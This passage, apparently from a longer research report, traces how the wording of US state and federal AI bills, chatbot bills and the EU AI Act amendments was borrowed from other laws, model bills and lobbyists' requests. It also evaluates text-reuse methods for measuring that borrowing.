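| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
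| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protections | None | Yes | None |
| University research | Exempt | No exemption | Exempt |
| Filing on who owns the developer | None | None | Required |

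New York took California's definitions and dropped its own ban on risky releases, but kept its reporting deadline and university exemption. The ownership filing was in neither earlier text. The amended act still applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a limit California's law doesn't have.

New York made small changes even to the passages it copied. California requires large developers to describe how they "approach" a list of risk-management tasks, and New York changed "approach" to "handle." Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the difference may have no practical effect.

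A probable mistake in New York's amendments is more revealing. The bill containing them, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts certain reports from public disclosure, including those on the risks of a developer's internal use of its models. It cites section 1421 for these reports, but the duty to send them to the state is in section 1422. In SB 53, that duty is in the section on safety frameworks and transparency, which corresponds to New York's section 1421. New York's drafters seem to have moved the duty and forgotten to update the reference. This mistake would be good evidence of copying even if nobody had reported on the negotiations.

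Summaries of the two laws can mislead a researcher who doesn't check them against the bills. Cooley's lawyers say the 2026 amendments removed an audit requirement and a section on whistleblowers, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 contained neither. New York's legislators had already cut both, as MultiState explains, so California's law wasn't the reason. Gluck gives SB 53's threshold as 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". That is the original RAISE wording, so a reader who took it for a quotation from SB 53 might conclude that California had copied New York.

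The evidence of influence is also unusually good here, because the June 2025 text shows what New York would have enacted if Hochul had simply signed it, and the negotiations explain why it changed. Without SB 53, the revenue test would probably not have been $500 million. It is less certain that the ban on risky releases would have survived, because Hochul might have insisted on a weaker law anyway and taken its wording from elsewhere.

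New York's law could have ended up with this wording without any advocate proposing it there. Several advocacy groups supported SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it after what Bogen calls "substantive involvement". If any of them suggested a phrase that ended up in California's law, Hochul's staff could have copied it without knowing who suggested it. A researcher who then treated the phrase's appearance in each law as a separate success for its author would overstate that author's influence.

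### Illinois and the federal drafts

Illinois became the third state with such a law in the summer of 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* also names both states' laws as models for SB 315.

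California's and New York's laws have the same threshold, so it can't show which one Illinois relied on. Other provisions can, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares several. Illinois has New York's 72-hour deadline, $3 million maximum for repeat violations and ownership filings. It also has whistleblower protections like California's, which New York's law lacks. Its drafters probably worked from both laws. Neither law requires independent audits, as Illinois does, so that idea came from somewhere else. Bores's bill included audits when he introduced it, so its early versions are one place to look.

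In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and uses California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But a company would need revenue of more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer, and the harm would no longer have to come from a "single incident".

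The sponsors openly acknowledge the connection. A document from Trahan's office describes the three states' frontier laws as being "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also block states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, so the federal version would displace the laws it came from. The sponsors had not formally introduced the discussion draft when the Institute for Law & AI (2026) analysed it.

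A few days before the draft came out, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. The order contains no compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the order leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to set the number.

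## Comparing AI bills with model legislation

New York copied its law from another state. Legislators also copy from model bills, and political scientists were studying this practice long before there were model bills on AI. Their results help explain where borrowed text is most likely to appear.

### Who uses model bills

Most research on how policies spread between states has recorded only which states adopted a policy and when. These records can't show whether legislators took the idea from a neighbouring state or from a lobby group active in both. *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks* (Garrett and Jansa, 2015) compares the texts of the laws for two policies with well-known model bills. Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group, wrote one restricting insurance coverage of abortion. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which companies and mostly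 Republican state legislators draft model bills together, had one on the use of force in self-defence, known as "stand your ground".

Garrett and Jansa scored the similarity of the laws on each policy from 0 to 1 and linked each state to the state or group whose text its law most resembled. In both of the resulting networks, the interest group was more central than any state. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015), a summary of the research, gives the example of Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law. The law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model and copies whole passages word for word, though its drafters extended it to business owners.

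The self-defence result is hard to interpret because ALEC's model followed a similar law Florida passed in early 2005. A state that copied Florida's law would also score highly against ALEC's text, and small edits could change which of the two its law appears closer to. The same problem affects *The role of super interest groups in public policy diffusion*, which compares ALEC's template with state bills and laws and concludes that ALEC had sustained influence over a growing number of states.

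Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, asked which legislators rely on ALEC. He argues that bills take time and expertise to write, and that ALEC offers legislators finished bills, research, and expert witnesses for $50 a year. Companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. To test his argument, he combined a 1995 survey of state legislators with a leaked ALEC scorecard listing 231 laws that states had based on ALEC's model bills that year.

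The median state had passed three such laws. His statistical model predicts 14 in the state where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, as opposed to other duties such as campaigning, and about two where they spent the largest. States with less professional legislatures, meaning part-time and thinly staffed ones, also passed more of these laws, especially if the state was conservative. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislature was 11 laws in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal, though the gap of three could be due to chance.

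Hertel-Fernandez also examined the records of 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half had written or sponsored at least one ALEC bill, including about 36% of those who weren't Republicans. ALEC bills made up a predicted 17% of the legislation sponsored by members with no committee leadership post, but only 7% of that sponsored by members with three or more. One Oregon representative, who called ALEC "a great resource", said his staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week.

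The scorecard covers only one year, and ALEC compiled it. However, it was for internal use, and Hertel-Fernandez found matching legislation for nearly all the entries he checked. He acknowledges that he can't tell from his figures whether the same legislators would have rejected the bills if they had had more staff. Jansa and Garrett also mention research by Mary Kroeger that seems to conflict with his, since she found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both findings could be right, because a senior legislator who sponsors 40 bills may include more of ALEC's than a newcomer who sponsors five, even if ALEC's are a smaller share of what the senior legislator sponsors.

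*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, a larger study by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state bills from 1995 to 2013. It estimates that legislators derived 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws from the proposals, or about 0.8% of all bills and 0.7% of all laws. Bills derived from the proposals therefore became law about as often as other bills. These totals include bills that shared only a proposal's underlying concepts, so they don't measure copied wording alone. Legislatures with few staff and short sessions were again more likely to use the proposals.

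Staffing also seems to affect how much states copy from each other. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray) compared laws on 12 policies and found that less professional legislatures copied more text from states that had acted earlier, most likely because they had less money for staff. *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Jansa and Hansen, 2020) found that states reword complex policies more than simple ones. AI regulation is fairly complex, so a search for near-verbatim sentences may miss more borrowing in AI laws than in self-defence laws.

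### The ACLU and Brown University study

For the joint report by the ACLU and Brown University, Pham and colleagues compared the text of AI bills from Open States, a public database of state and federal legislation. They included any bill that contained "artificial intelligence" or a phrase such as "automated decision". Bills with only other keywords, such as "facial recognition" or "deep fake", had to use them at least four times or often enough relative to the bill's length. This rule excluded an Arizona bill on pornography that mentioned facial recognition once.

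The team left out about 89 budget bills, which cover too many subjects, and Puerto Rico's bills, which are mostly in Spanish. That left 1,804 bills, 240 of them federal. Roughly 30% of the bills mainly set up task forces, so they were unlikely to match a template for regulating companies.

Two decisions about the text could have hidden some borrowing. The team used only the latest version of each bill, so the search would miss a copied passage that legislators later removed. They also trimmed the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping the first 1,000 characters of each, plus the 1,000 characters before and 2,000 after each AI keyword. On average, 23% of a trimmed bill's words remained. If a long privacy bill copied a section on data security that didn't mention AI, trimming would probably have removed it before the search.

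Pham and colleagues compared the bills with three models:

- Workday's draft on automated decisions, which The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future, made public in March 2024.
- The Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, released in December 2023.
- ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, completed in August 2024.

They split the texts into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and scored each pair with a version of edit distance. This measure compares the shorter sentence with the most similar stretch of the longer one, so adding a clause to a copied sentence doesn't lower the score much. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences from the model legislation scored 80% or more against it.

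| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each, Washington 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The table contains at most 25 different bills, or 1.4% of the sample. It counts only bills that closely follow one of three templates, not all AI bills with borrowed text. The rows are also hard to compare because the Lawyers' Committee's model is longer than the others. Ten sentences are a smaller part of it, and it has more sentences that could match a bill by chance.

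A more serious problem is that some bills were written before the models they match were published. Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee's model, which the group didn't release until that December. The sponsors may have seen an early draft, the Committee may have copied from the bills, or both may have used an older text. Three bills from 2023 match Workday's model, and Pham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the company had already shared its draft with legislators or had based it partly on the bills. Some of ALEC's matches may have the same problem, because most state legislatures had finished for the year by the time it completed its model in August 2024.

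The direction is much clearer for the federal AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2024, nine months after the Lawyers' Committee released its model. Pham and colleagues plotted every sentence of the bill against every sentence of the model, with darker points for closer matches. Two identical texts produce a diagonal line of dark points from corner to corner. The plot for these two is nearly a straight line, so the bill has mostly the same sentences as the model, in the same order.

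The line breaks at the model's Title III, on data security, because the bill leaves that title out. The plot can't show why, so someone would have to ask Markey's staff, who might have considered data security a separate issue or thought the title would lose them votes. The Lawyers' Committee endorsed the bill, which fits the evidence of borrowing, though the ACLU endorsed it too. Readers can check the match in an interactive version of the plot.

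### Workday's bill, by hand and by program

The study's results for Workday can be compared with a reporter's. In March 2024 The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* identified bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington that closely resembled central parts of the company's draft. Pham and colleagues' program found five of the six. Connecticut's SB 2 didn't have enough matching sentences, and the program added Oklahoma's HB 3835. (That would make six bills for 2024, but the study counts five. It may have dated one of them to 2023, since New York carries unfinished bills over from the first year of a session to the second.)

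The Record focused on one provision, which limits the rules to software that a company has developed, marketed or modified "to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". Bills in at least six states included versions of it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law", because employers could say that a person makes the final decision, and the bills required no independent audit to check this. Workday replied that the law should distinguish between software that controls a decision and software that informs a person who remains accountable for it.

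A single provision like this can decide which companies a law covers, but it can supply only one or two of the ten sentences the program required. Connecticut's bill could therefore contain the most important part of Workday's draft and still fall below the threshold. The wording may also have changed, since the bill's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that he was still refining it, and Pham and colleagues used the latest version. Trimming could have removed other matches if the bill was long enough.

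Lowering the threshold to one sentence wouldn't solve the problem, because many bills share a standard sentence about enforcement or definitions. It would be better to keep the ten-sentence rule for finding copied bills and search separately for a few provisions that a lawyer has picked out as important. The program is useful for finding matches like the Oklahoma bill, because a reporter can compare a handful of bills closely but is unlikely to read 1,804 of them looking for one more match.

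Evidence from outside the texts gives a different ranking of the states. Some of the best evidence that a sponsor had seen Workday's draft comes from Connecticut, where Maroney said that company executives sent it to him and that he considered their ideas. In Washington, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill. In California, the press release announcing Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill quoted a Workday executive who was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

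Illinois has the most matches with Workday's draft, yet the company said it hadn't lobbied on AI governance there or in Rhode Island. That may well be true, because the sponsors in those states could have received the text from colleagues or copied another state's bill. Shavers said he had spoken to a California legislator about the bill there. Maroney ran a working group for legislators from many states, and a Workday executive presented the company's ideas to it on 1 March 2024, though the Illinois and Rhode Island bills were already public by then. A company's wording can therefore reach a state where it has no lobbyist, and a search of that state's lobbying register wouldn't reveal this.

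Pham and colleagues suggest that news coverage and opposition from campaigners may partly explain why matches with Workday's draft fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Another possible explanation is that legislators who wanted a template could now copy the broad AI law Colorado passed in 2024 instead of a company's draft. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that at least 20 states considered bills modelled on Colorado's law in 2025. The study also stopped in April, although most states have introduced the majority of their bills by then. With numbers this small, a few sponsors could have produced the whole decline.

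### The chatbot bills of 2026

Chatbots became a popular subject for state legislators in 2026, largely because of concern about children. A tracker by Gluck and Fryc (2026) for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. That March, *Six states, one playbook*, published by the AI news site Transformer, reported that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska were "strikingly similar" to Oregon's SB 1546, which had just passed. The six bills had the same structure as Oregon's law but added similar limits that favoured companies.

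All of the six bills except Georgia's exempt chatbots that are part of another service, which could include those of Google and Meta. The bills also restrict lawsuits by people who are harmed, and the strictest leave enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Finally, they limit when a company has to treat a user as a child, though the wording varies. Hawaii's bill requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, while Arizona's extra rules protect only minors who hold an account.

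Transformer concludes that the similarities suggest some form of coordination. That suspicion is reasonable, but companies often ask legislators to leave enforcement to the attorney general and to exempt certain products. If lobbyists made the same requests in six states, the bills could end up with similar exemptions even if nobody had written a model bill. The differences between Hawaii's and Arizona's wording fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a shared template. A program could help distinguish between the two explanations by comparing the exemptions word for word, since matching wording is stronger evidence of a shared template than similar structure is.

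Some evidence suggests that Google was involved. The company publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii on 18 March. NPR reported that Google had taken part in drafting. Google and the bills' sponsors didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi, vice president of the trade group Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he hadn't seen any model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators.

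Bagchi's statement is a plausible explanation of how the bills came to be similar without a model bill, but it doesn't rule one out, since he could speak only about what he had seen. The Workday case was easier to investigate because a reporter had the company's draft. Nobody has published an equivalent document for the chatbot bills.

It is also unclear which existing law the sponsors started from. NPR named California's SB 243 as the model for several states, whereas Transformer pointed to Oregon. Both could be right if Oregon's drafters borrowed from SB 243, which California's governor had signed in October 2025. SB 243 requires chatbot operators to disclose certain information, reduce risks and protect minors, and it lets injured people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). If the sponsors started from California's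 law, somebody removed or narrowed the right to sue.

Nebraska's bill was in committee by 18 February, and Oregon's legislature didn't pass SB 1546 until March, so the Nebraska sponsor couldn't have copied the finished law, though an earlier version of the Oregon bill might have been available. A researcher should therefore compare the first published version of each of the six bills with California's law and with every version of Oregon's. If the six bills contain a distinctive change that Oregon made to California's wording, they probably took that wording from Oregon rather than directly from California.

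Definitions may offer another clue to a shared source. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, sorts state chatbot laws by how they define the services they cover. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska share the broadest definition, which covers conversational AI services open to the general public. Three of these states are on Transformer's list, but IAPP doesn't put Oregon or California in the group. If the four laws share exact wording that neither Oregon nor California used, they may draw on another text, which could be an unpublished model or the first of the four bills.

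A shared approach is weaker evidence of borrowing than shared wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found eleven ways of defining a chatbot in the bills it reviewed. If the 98 bills in the tracker were split evenly among these approaches, about nine bills would use each one, so we would expect many pairs of bills to share an approach by chance.

A bill that seems to have failed is still worth following. Transformer expected Nebraska's LB 1185 to die in committee, but the state enacted a chatbot law and is on IAPP's list. The text of LB 1185 may have passed as part of another bill, as often happens in Congress.

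### Templates that still need tracing

Opponents of the industry's bills have written templates too. In January 2026 the advocacy groups Consumer Federation of America, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay published a model bill, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). More than 70 organisations endorsed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. In April the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, published *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), which links to The Record's investigation of Workday and to bills from California, Maine and Texas.

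ALEC has also adopted four model policies on AI over about two years, starting with the 2024 act in Pham and colleagues' study. It approved 74 model policies on all subjects at its 2026 annual meeting. Its *State AI Policy Toolkit* includes a ban on taxes that single out AI and a Right to Compute Act, which would protect people's right to own and use computing equipment.

No one appears to have published a trace of these newer templates through the 2026 legislative sessions. The bills that Pham and colleagues studied end in April 2025, before most of the templates existed. Their method would work on later bills, but a high score would be hard to interpret because the templates also contain borrowed language. Winters and colleagues say they used language from existing laws and bills wherever possible, so a state bill could match their model in many places because both copied California's language.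 ALEC says that a 2025 Montana bill, SB 212, inspired its Right to Compute Act, so a later state bill that resembles the act might be based on the Montana bill instead.

To find out whether a legislator used the template itself, a researcher would first have to remove every passage of the template that appears in an older bill. The remaining wording, including any changes to the copied passages, could show that the legislator did. For ALEC's act, that means comparing it with Montana's bill before searching any other state's bills.

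## Comparing drafts before and after lobbying

A search for model bills compares a template with a bill. When a government publishes a draft before the final version, a researcher can also check what changed between them. Wording then counts as uptake only if it appears in the outsider's request and the final text but not in the earlier draft.

Suppose legislators publish a draft bill on AI incidents in January, two groups write to them about it in February, and the bill becomes law in May.

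| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Draft, January | A large developer shall report a serious incident to the attorney general within 15 days. |
| Trade association's letter | The clause should read: "A large developer shall report a serious incident to the attorney general within 15 days of confirming that the incident occurred." |
| Consumer group's letter | We support the duty to report a serious incident to the attorney general within 15 days. |
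| Law, May | A large developer shall report a serious incident to the attorney general within 15 days of confirming that the incident occurred. |

Researchers need to compare the letters with the earlier draft as well as the law, because both groups' letters share wording with the law but only the trade association contributed any of it. The association's letter shares a run of 21 words with the law. The first 15 were already in the draft, and the association added the last six, which let a company wait until it has confirmed an incident before the 15 days begin. The consumer group's letter shares a run of 11 words with the law, all repeated from the draft.

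If R, F and D are the sets of three-word shingles in the request, the final text and the draft, then:

Uptake = (R ∩ F) \ D

The backslash means "leaving out whatever is also in". The trade association's letter shares 19 shingles with the law. Of those, 13 are also in the draft, so the letter's uptake is six. The consumer group's letter shares nine shingles with the law, but all nine are in the draft, so its uptake is zero.

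The researcher has to use the last draft published before the association's request. If legislators had already added the six words in an amendment on 1 February, the association may have been quoting that amendment.

### What the comparison misses

The method finds only added words. If a company asks legislators to delete a clause protecting whistleblowers and they do, the law contains no wording to match to the request. A researcher can look for deletions by listing the passages that disappeared from the draft and checking who had asked for their removal. A requested deletion is weaker evidence of influence than copied wording, because a deletion looks the same whoever asked for it.

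Delays are nearly as hard to find. A letter asking for "more time to prepare" may lead legislators to change a date from 2027 to 2028, but the new date matches nothing in the letter.

Some successful lobbying happens before there is a draft. If a company persuades a minister's staff not to propose a licensing scheme, the scheme will appear in neither the draft nor the law, and the company has no reason to mention it in a public comment. If the staff instead accept a lobbyist's clause before they publish the first draft, anyone comparing the drafts will count the clause as the government's own.

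### Matching comments to US federal rules

Spangher and colleagues made this comparison using DOCKET, their collection of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules. Federal rulemaking suits the method because agencies publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule.

The team first used language models to break the documents into provisions, each a single duty, permission, prohibition, condition or exception. This produced about 302,000 provisions from 17,198 proposed rules and 374,000 from 22,400 final rules. The models also extracted 13.6 million claims from the comments. To keep letter-writing campaigns from dominating the data, the team used MinHash to group near-identical comments and took claims from only one comment in each group. The largest group had about 98,000 copies of a comment on national monuments.

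The team then matched claims to provisions in three steps. A search using embeddings picked out likely pairs, a smaller trained model discarded the weak ones, and a language model classified the rest as matches or non-matches. On pairs held back for testing, the search alone had an F1 score of 0.49, and adding the smaller model raised this to 0.69. The smaller model scored below 0.1 for six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, though each of these had at most 25 true matches in the test. As a check on the last step, a second language model gave the same answer on 93% of 1,000 pairs, although two models can make the same mistake.

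A better test came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which cited individual comments when it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017. The pipeline found 88% of about 1,200 known links between comments and the agency's responses. At first the judge agreed with only 67% of a set of known links, because it tended to treat a comment as unanswered if the agency had rejected it. After the team revised the judge's instructions to say that a response can address opponents as well as supporters, agreement rose to 96%.

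The matches come from about 8.3 million of the 42.3 million comments, the usable ones on the government's main rulemaking website. Another 30.6 million went to the FCC, and the team hasn't yet run the matching on those, apart from that test.

### How often agencies used commenters' words

To measure uptake, Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs, each with a comment and a matching provision in a final rule. The agency had modified the provision since the proposal in 800 pairs and added it in the other 200. A language model classified each pair.

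| Result | Modified provisions | Added provisions | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct uptake: the rule has specific wording from the comment that the proposal lacked | 10.8% | 26% | 13.8% |
| The agency met the concern in its own words | 11.8% | 32% | 15.8% |
| Same topic only, or the agency rejected the suggestion | 77.4% | 42% | 70.4% |

The overall rate of 13.8% depends on the mix of pairs. An equal number of modified and added provisions would have given about 18%.

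The agencies' own explanations support the labels. Agencies have to respond to significant comments, and the model found direct uptake for 74% of the comments they said they agreed with, 53% of those they partly agreed with, and 2.6% of those they disagreed with. If the model were mostly detecting a subject's ordinary vocabulary, we would expect rejected comments to show almost as much uptake as accepted ones.

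As a further check, a person judged 70 of the pairs without seeing the model's labels. The model had labelled 51 of them direct uptake, and the checker confirmed 80% of those. If the same share of all the direct-uptake labels is right, the headline figure falls:

13.8% × 0.80 ≈ 11%

The same calculation lowers the rate to about 9% for modified provisions and about 21% for added provisions. The corrected overall rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 12%, because the correction relies on only 51 labels.

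This correction removes about 28 false labels from the 138 pairs labelled direct uptake, but it doesn't add cases that the model missed. If the model missed 28 real cases among the other 862 pairs, or about 3%, the figure would return to 13.8%. The checker found copied language in most of the 19 pairs with other labels, and Spangher and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't inflate the rate. They are probably right, but if "most" held for all 862 pairs, agencies would have copied from more than half of the comments in the sample, which is hard to believe. The checker saw the shared words highlighted, which may have made ordinary phrases look copied.

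The 26% figure for added provisions is less reliable than the 10.8% figure for modified ones. For a modified provision, the model was given the proposal, the comment and the final rule. For an added provision, it was given only the comment and the final rule, because an earlier step had found no counterpart in the proposal. If that step missed a counterpart that the agency had moved or reworded, wording from the proposal would be treated as new. The team changed about 20% of the labels after having a language model review the links between proposed and final provisions.

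Even a genuine three-text match may not have originated with the commenter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a restricted area of airspace that could be active on any weekday. A commenter objected that it would be used on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary restriction would be enough. The final rule limits use to 36 days a year. Because the number appears in the comment and the final rule but not in the proposed provision, it counts as uptake. But the commenter was describing the government's plans and may have taken the number from the FAA's own explanation of them. Commenters also quote research papers, so an agency may adopt wording that the commenter didn't write.

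These percentages cover only comments that the pipeline had matched to provisions the agency modified or added, so they don't give the chance that a comment will change a rule. Of the about 163,000 proposed provisions that the team could follow through to a final rule, agencies kept 80,246 unchanged, modified 12,466 and dropped 70,279. The uptake rate doesn't count commenters who asked for the removal of a provision that the agency then dropped. The rules also cover subjects as varied as fishing limits and wheelchairs on planes, so the results don't show how often the drafters of AI laws copy from outsiders.

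### Lobbyists' letters and senators' amendments

The closest earlier design comes from *Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019), a study of the Affordable Care Act. It linked the written requests of nearly 900 interest groups to the legislation that the Senate Finance Committee was considering in 2009. Senators offered 564 amendments to the draft in committee. An amendment is a proposed change to an existing text, so comparing requests with amendments largely accounts for what the earlier draft already said. The comparison also identifies the senator responsible for each change, and it can reveal deletions, because senators have to propose them in writing.

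McKay used plagiarism software along with other methods. An earlier article from the same project, *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018), reports that some letters and amendments had similar or identical language. The main results come from McKay's later book, which covers 866 groups and is summarized in the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. Campaign contributions raised a group's predicted probability of getting an amendment it wanted from 7% to 26%. If a group or its lobbyists hosted a fundraiser for a senator, the odds that the senator offered something the group had requested were at least three and a half times as high.

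Groups that had contributed to members of the committee also got more of what they asked for in the chairman's own draft, about 41% compared with 22% for groups that hadn't contributed.

Most of the small amendments in the study never entered the bill. However, McKay found in a conference paper, *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, that amendments with lobbyists' support were twice as likely as others to be accepted into the law.

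The effect of the contributions is harder to determine, because groups tend to give to senators who already agree with them, and those senators might have offered the same amendments anyway. Contributions had a larger effect when legislators had no strong preference, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The copied wording shows where an amendment's text came from, whatever the senator's reason for using it.

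### OpenAI's paper on the EU's AI Act

In Europe, lobbyists often send their requests directly to officials, so the requests can be the hardest of the three texts to get. In September 2022, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act to officials at the European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states. TIME magazine obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and published it in full. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compared the company's requests with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

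| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an amendment that would make AI systems "high risk" if people could mistake their output for authentic human work | The amendment is absent | Deletion |
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default | Earlier wording to that effect is gone, and "foundation models" have a shorter list of duties | Deletion and replacement |
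| Exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person then reviews | An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions | Addition |

A search for uptake would miss the first change and most of the second. Only the exemption could contain OpenAI's wording, and Perrigo's evidence is that it matches OpenAI's position. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", but he was judging its content. Since the paper is public, anyone can check whether the words match too. OpenAI also wanted to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy new assessment, but Perrigo doesn't report what became of that request.

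Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, reviewed the paper for TIME and concluded that "they got what they asked for." This is plainly true of the contested amendment, but it is less clear that the lobbying caused the outcome. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. Any of the three companies could have persuaded officials, or legislators could have decided for themselves that the amendment was too broad.

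There is good evidence that officials knew what OpenAI wanted. Three of its employees had met Commission officials in June 2022, and the Commission's record of the meeting notes the employees' worry that general-purpose systems would count as high risk. OpenAI told TIME it had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that the law had "evolved substantially" since then. A spokesperson said the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

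Perrigo describes Parliament's version as the final text, but Parliament still had to negotiate with the member states, and the EU didn't adopt the law until 2024. A full trace would follow each of the three changes into the adopted version. That version lets companies judge for themselves whether a system in a sensitive field is really high risk. If they decide it isn't, they have to list it in a public database. The next round of lobbying was partly about that database.

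### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) prints passages of the proposal beside requests from technology companies and their associations. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, and they present the similarities as evidence that the Commission adopted the industry's messages.

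A researcher can use the existing laws as the earlier draft to tell which wording came from a company and which was already in force.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Industry request | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data isn't personal for a company that can't identify the person | DigitalEurope: coded data isn't personal if the recipient can't reasonably re-identify people | Position |
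| People's requests for their own data | Companies may refuse if someone "abuses" the right | Google: companies may refuse if replying takes disproportionate effort | General aim, but on different grounds |
| Training AI on personal data | Allowed as a "legitimate interest" | CCIA and DigitalEurope: confirm "legitimate interest" as a basis | Position, and a term already in the GDPR |
| Cookies | No consent needed for a service to measure its own audience | Google: exempt "first-party audience measurement" | Specific position in different words |
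| Database of AI systems | Delete the duty to list systems that companies judge not to be high risk | Dot Europe: remove the same duty | Deletion |
| High-risk AI rules | Postpone by almost a year and a half | CCIA and DigitalEurope: wait at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | Delay |

(DigitalEurope, CCIA and Dot Europe are industry associations that represent large technology companies.)

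The second row shows how comparing only two texts can mislead. In August 2025, Google sent the German government a redrafted version of the GDPR's article on data requests. Google's version and the Commission's begin with the same 18 words, but all 18 were already in the GDPR. The new words that follow have nothing distinctive in common. Google's phrase "disproportionate effort" also appears in the Commission's proposal, but in a different passage, about removing sensitive data from AI training sets, and that phrase was already in the GDPR too.

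Google may still have had an indirect effect. Germany lobbied the Commission to limit data requests, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that technology companies were behind the German government's proposals. To test this, a researcher would compare Google's paper with the German paper, and the German paper with the Commission's text. If the idea of "abuse" first appears in the German paper, Google's draft isn't its source.

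In the passages that the two groups quote, none of the Commission's new wording clearly comes from a company's request, but several of the matched positions are quite specific. Dot Europe asked to remove the exact duty that the Commission proposed to delete, and the audience-measurement exemption was on Google's short list. These matches are better evidence of a connection than a shared preference for "legitimate interest", on which nearly every company and association had lobbied.

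Another possible source of the new definition of personal data is a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. The Commission and DigitalEurope could each have started from that ruling or from the arguments that led up to it.

Small deletions can matter too. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias where this is "strictly necessary". The Commission's proposal removes "strictly". Google and the association ITI had asked for the permission to cover all AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that the proposal grants this, but the sentence they quote covers only high-risk systems, so the claim can only be checked against the rest of the proposal.

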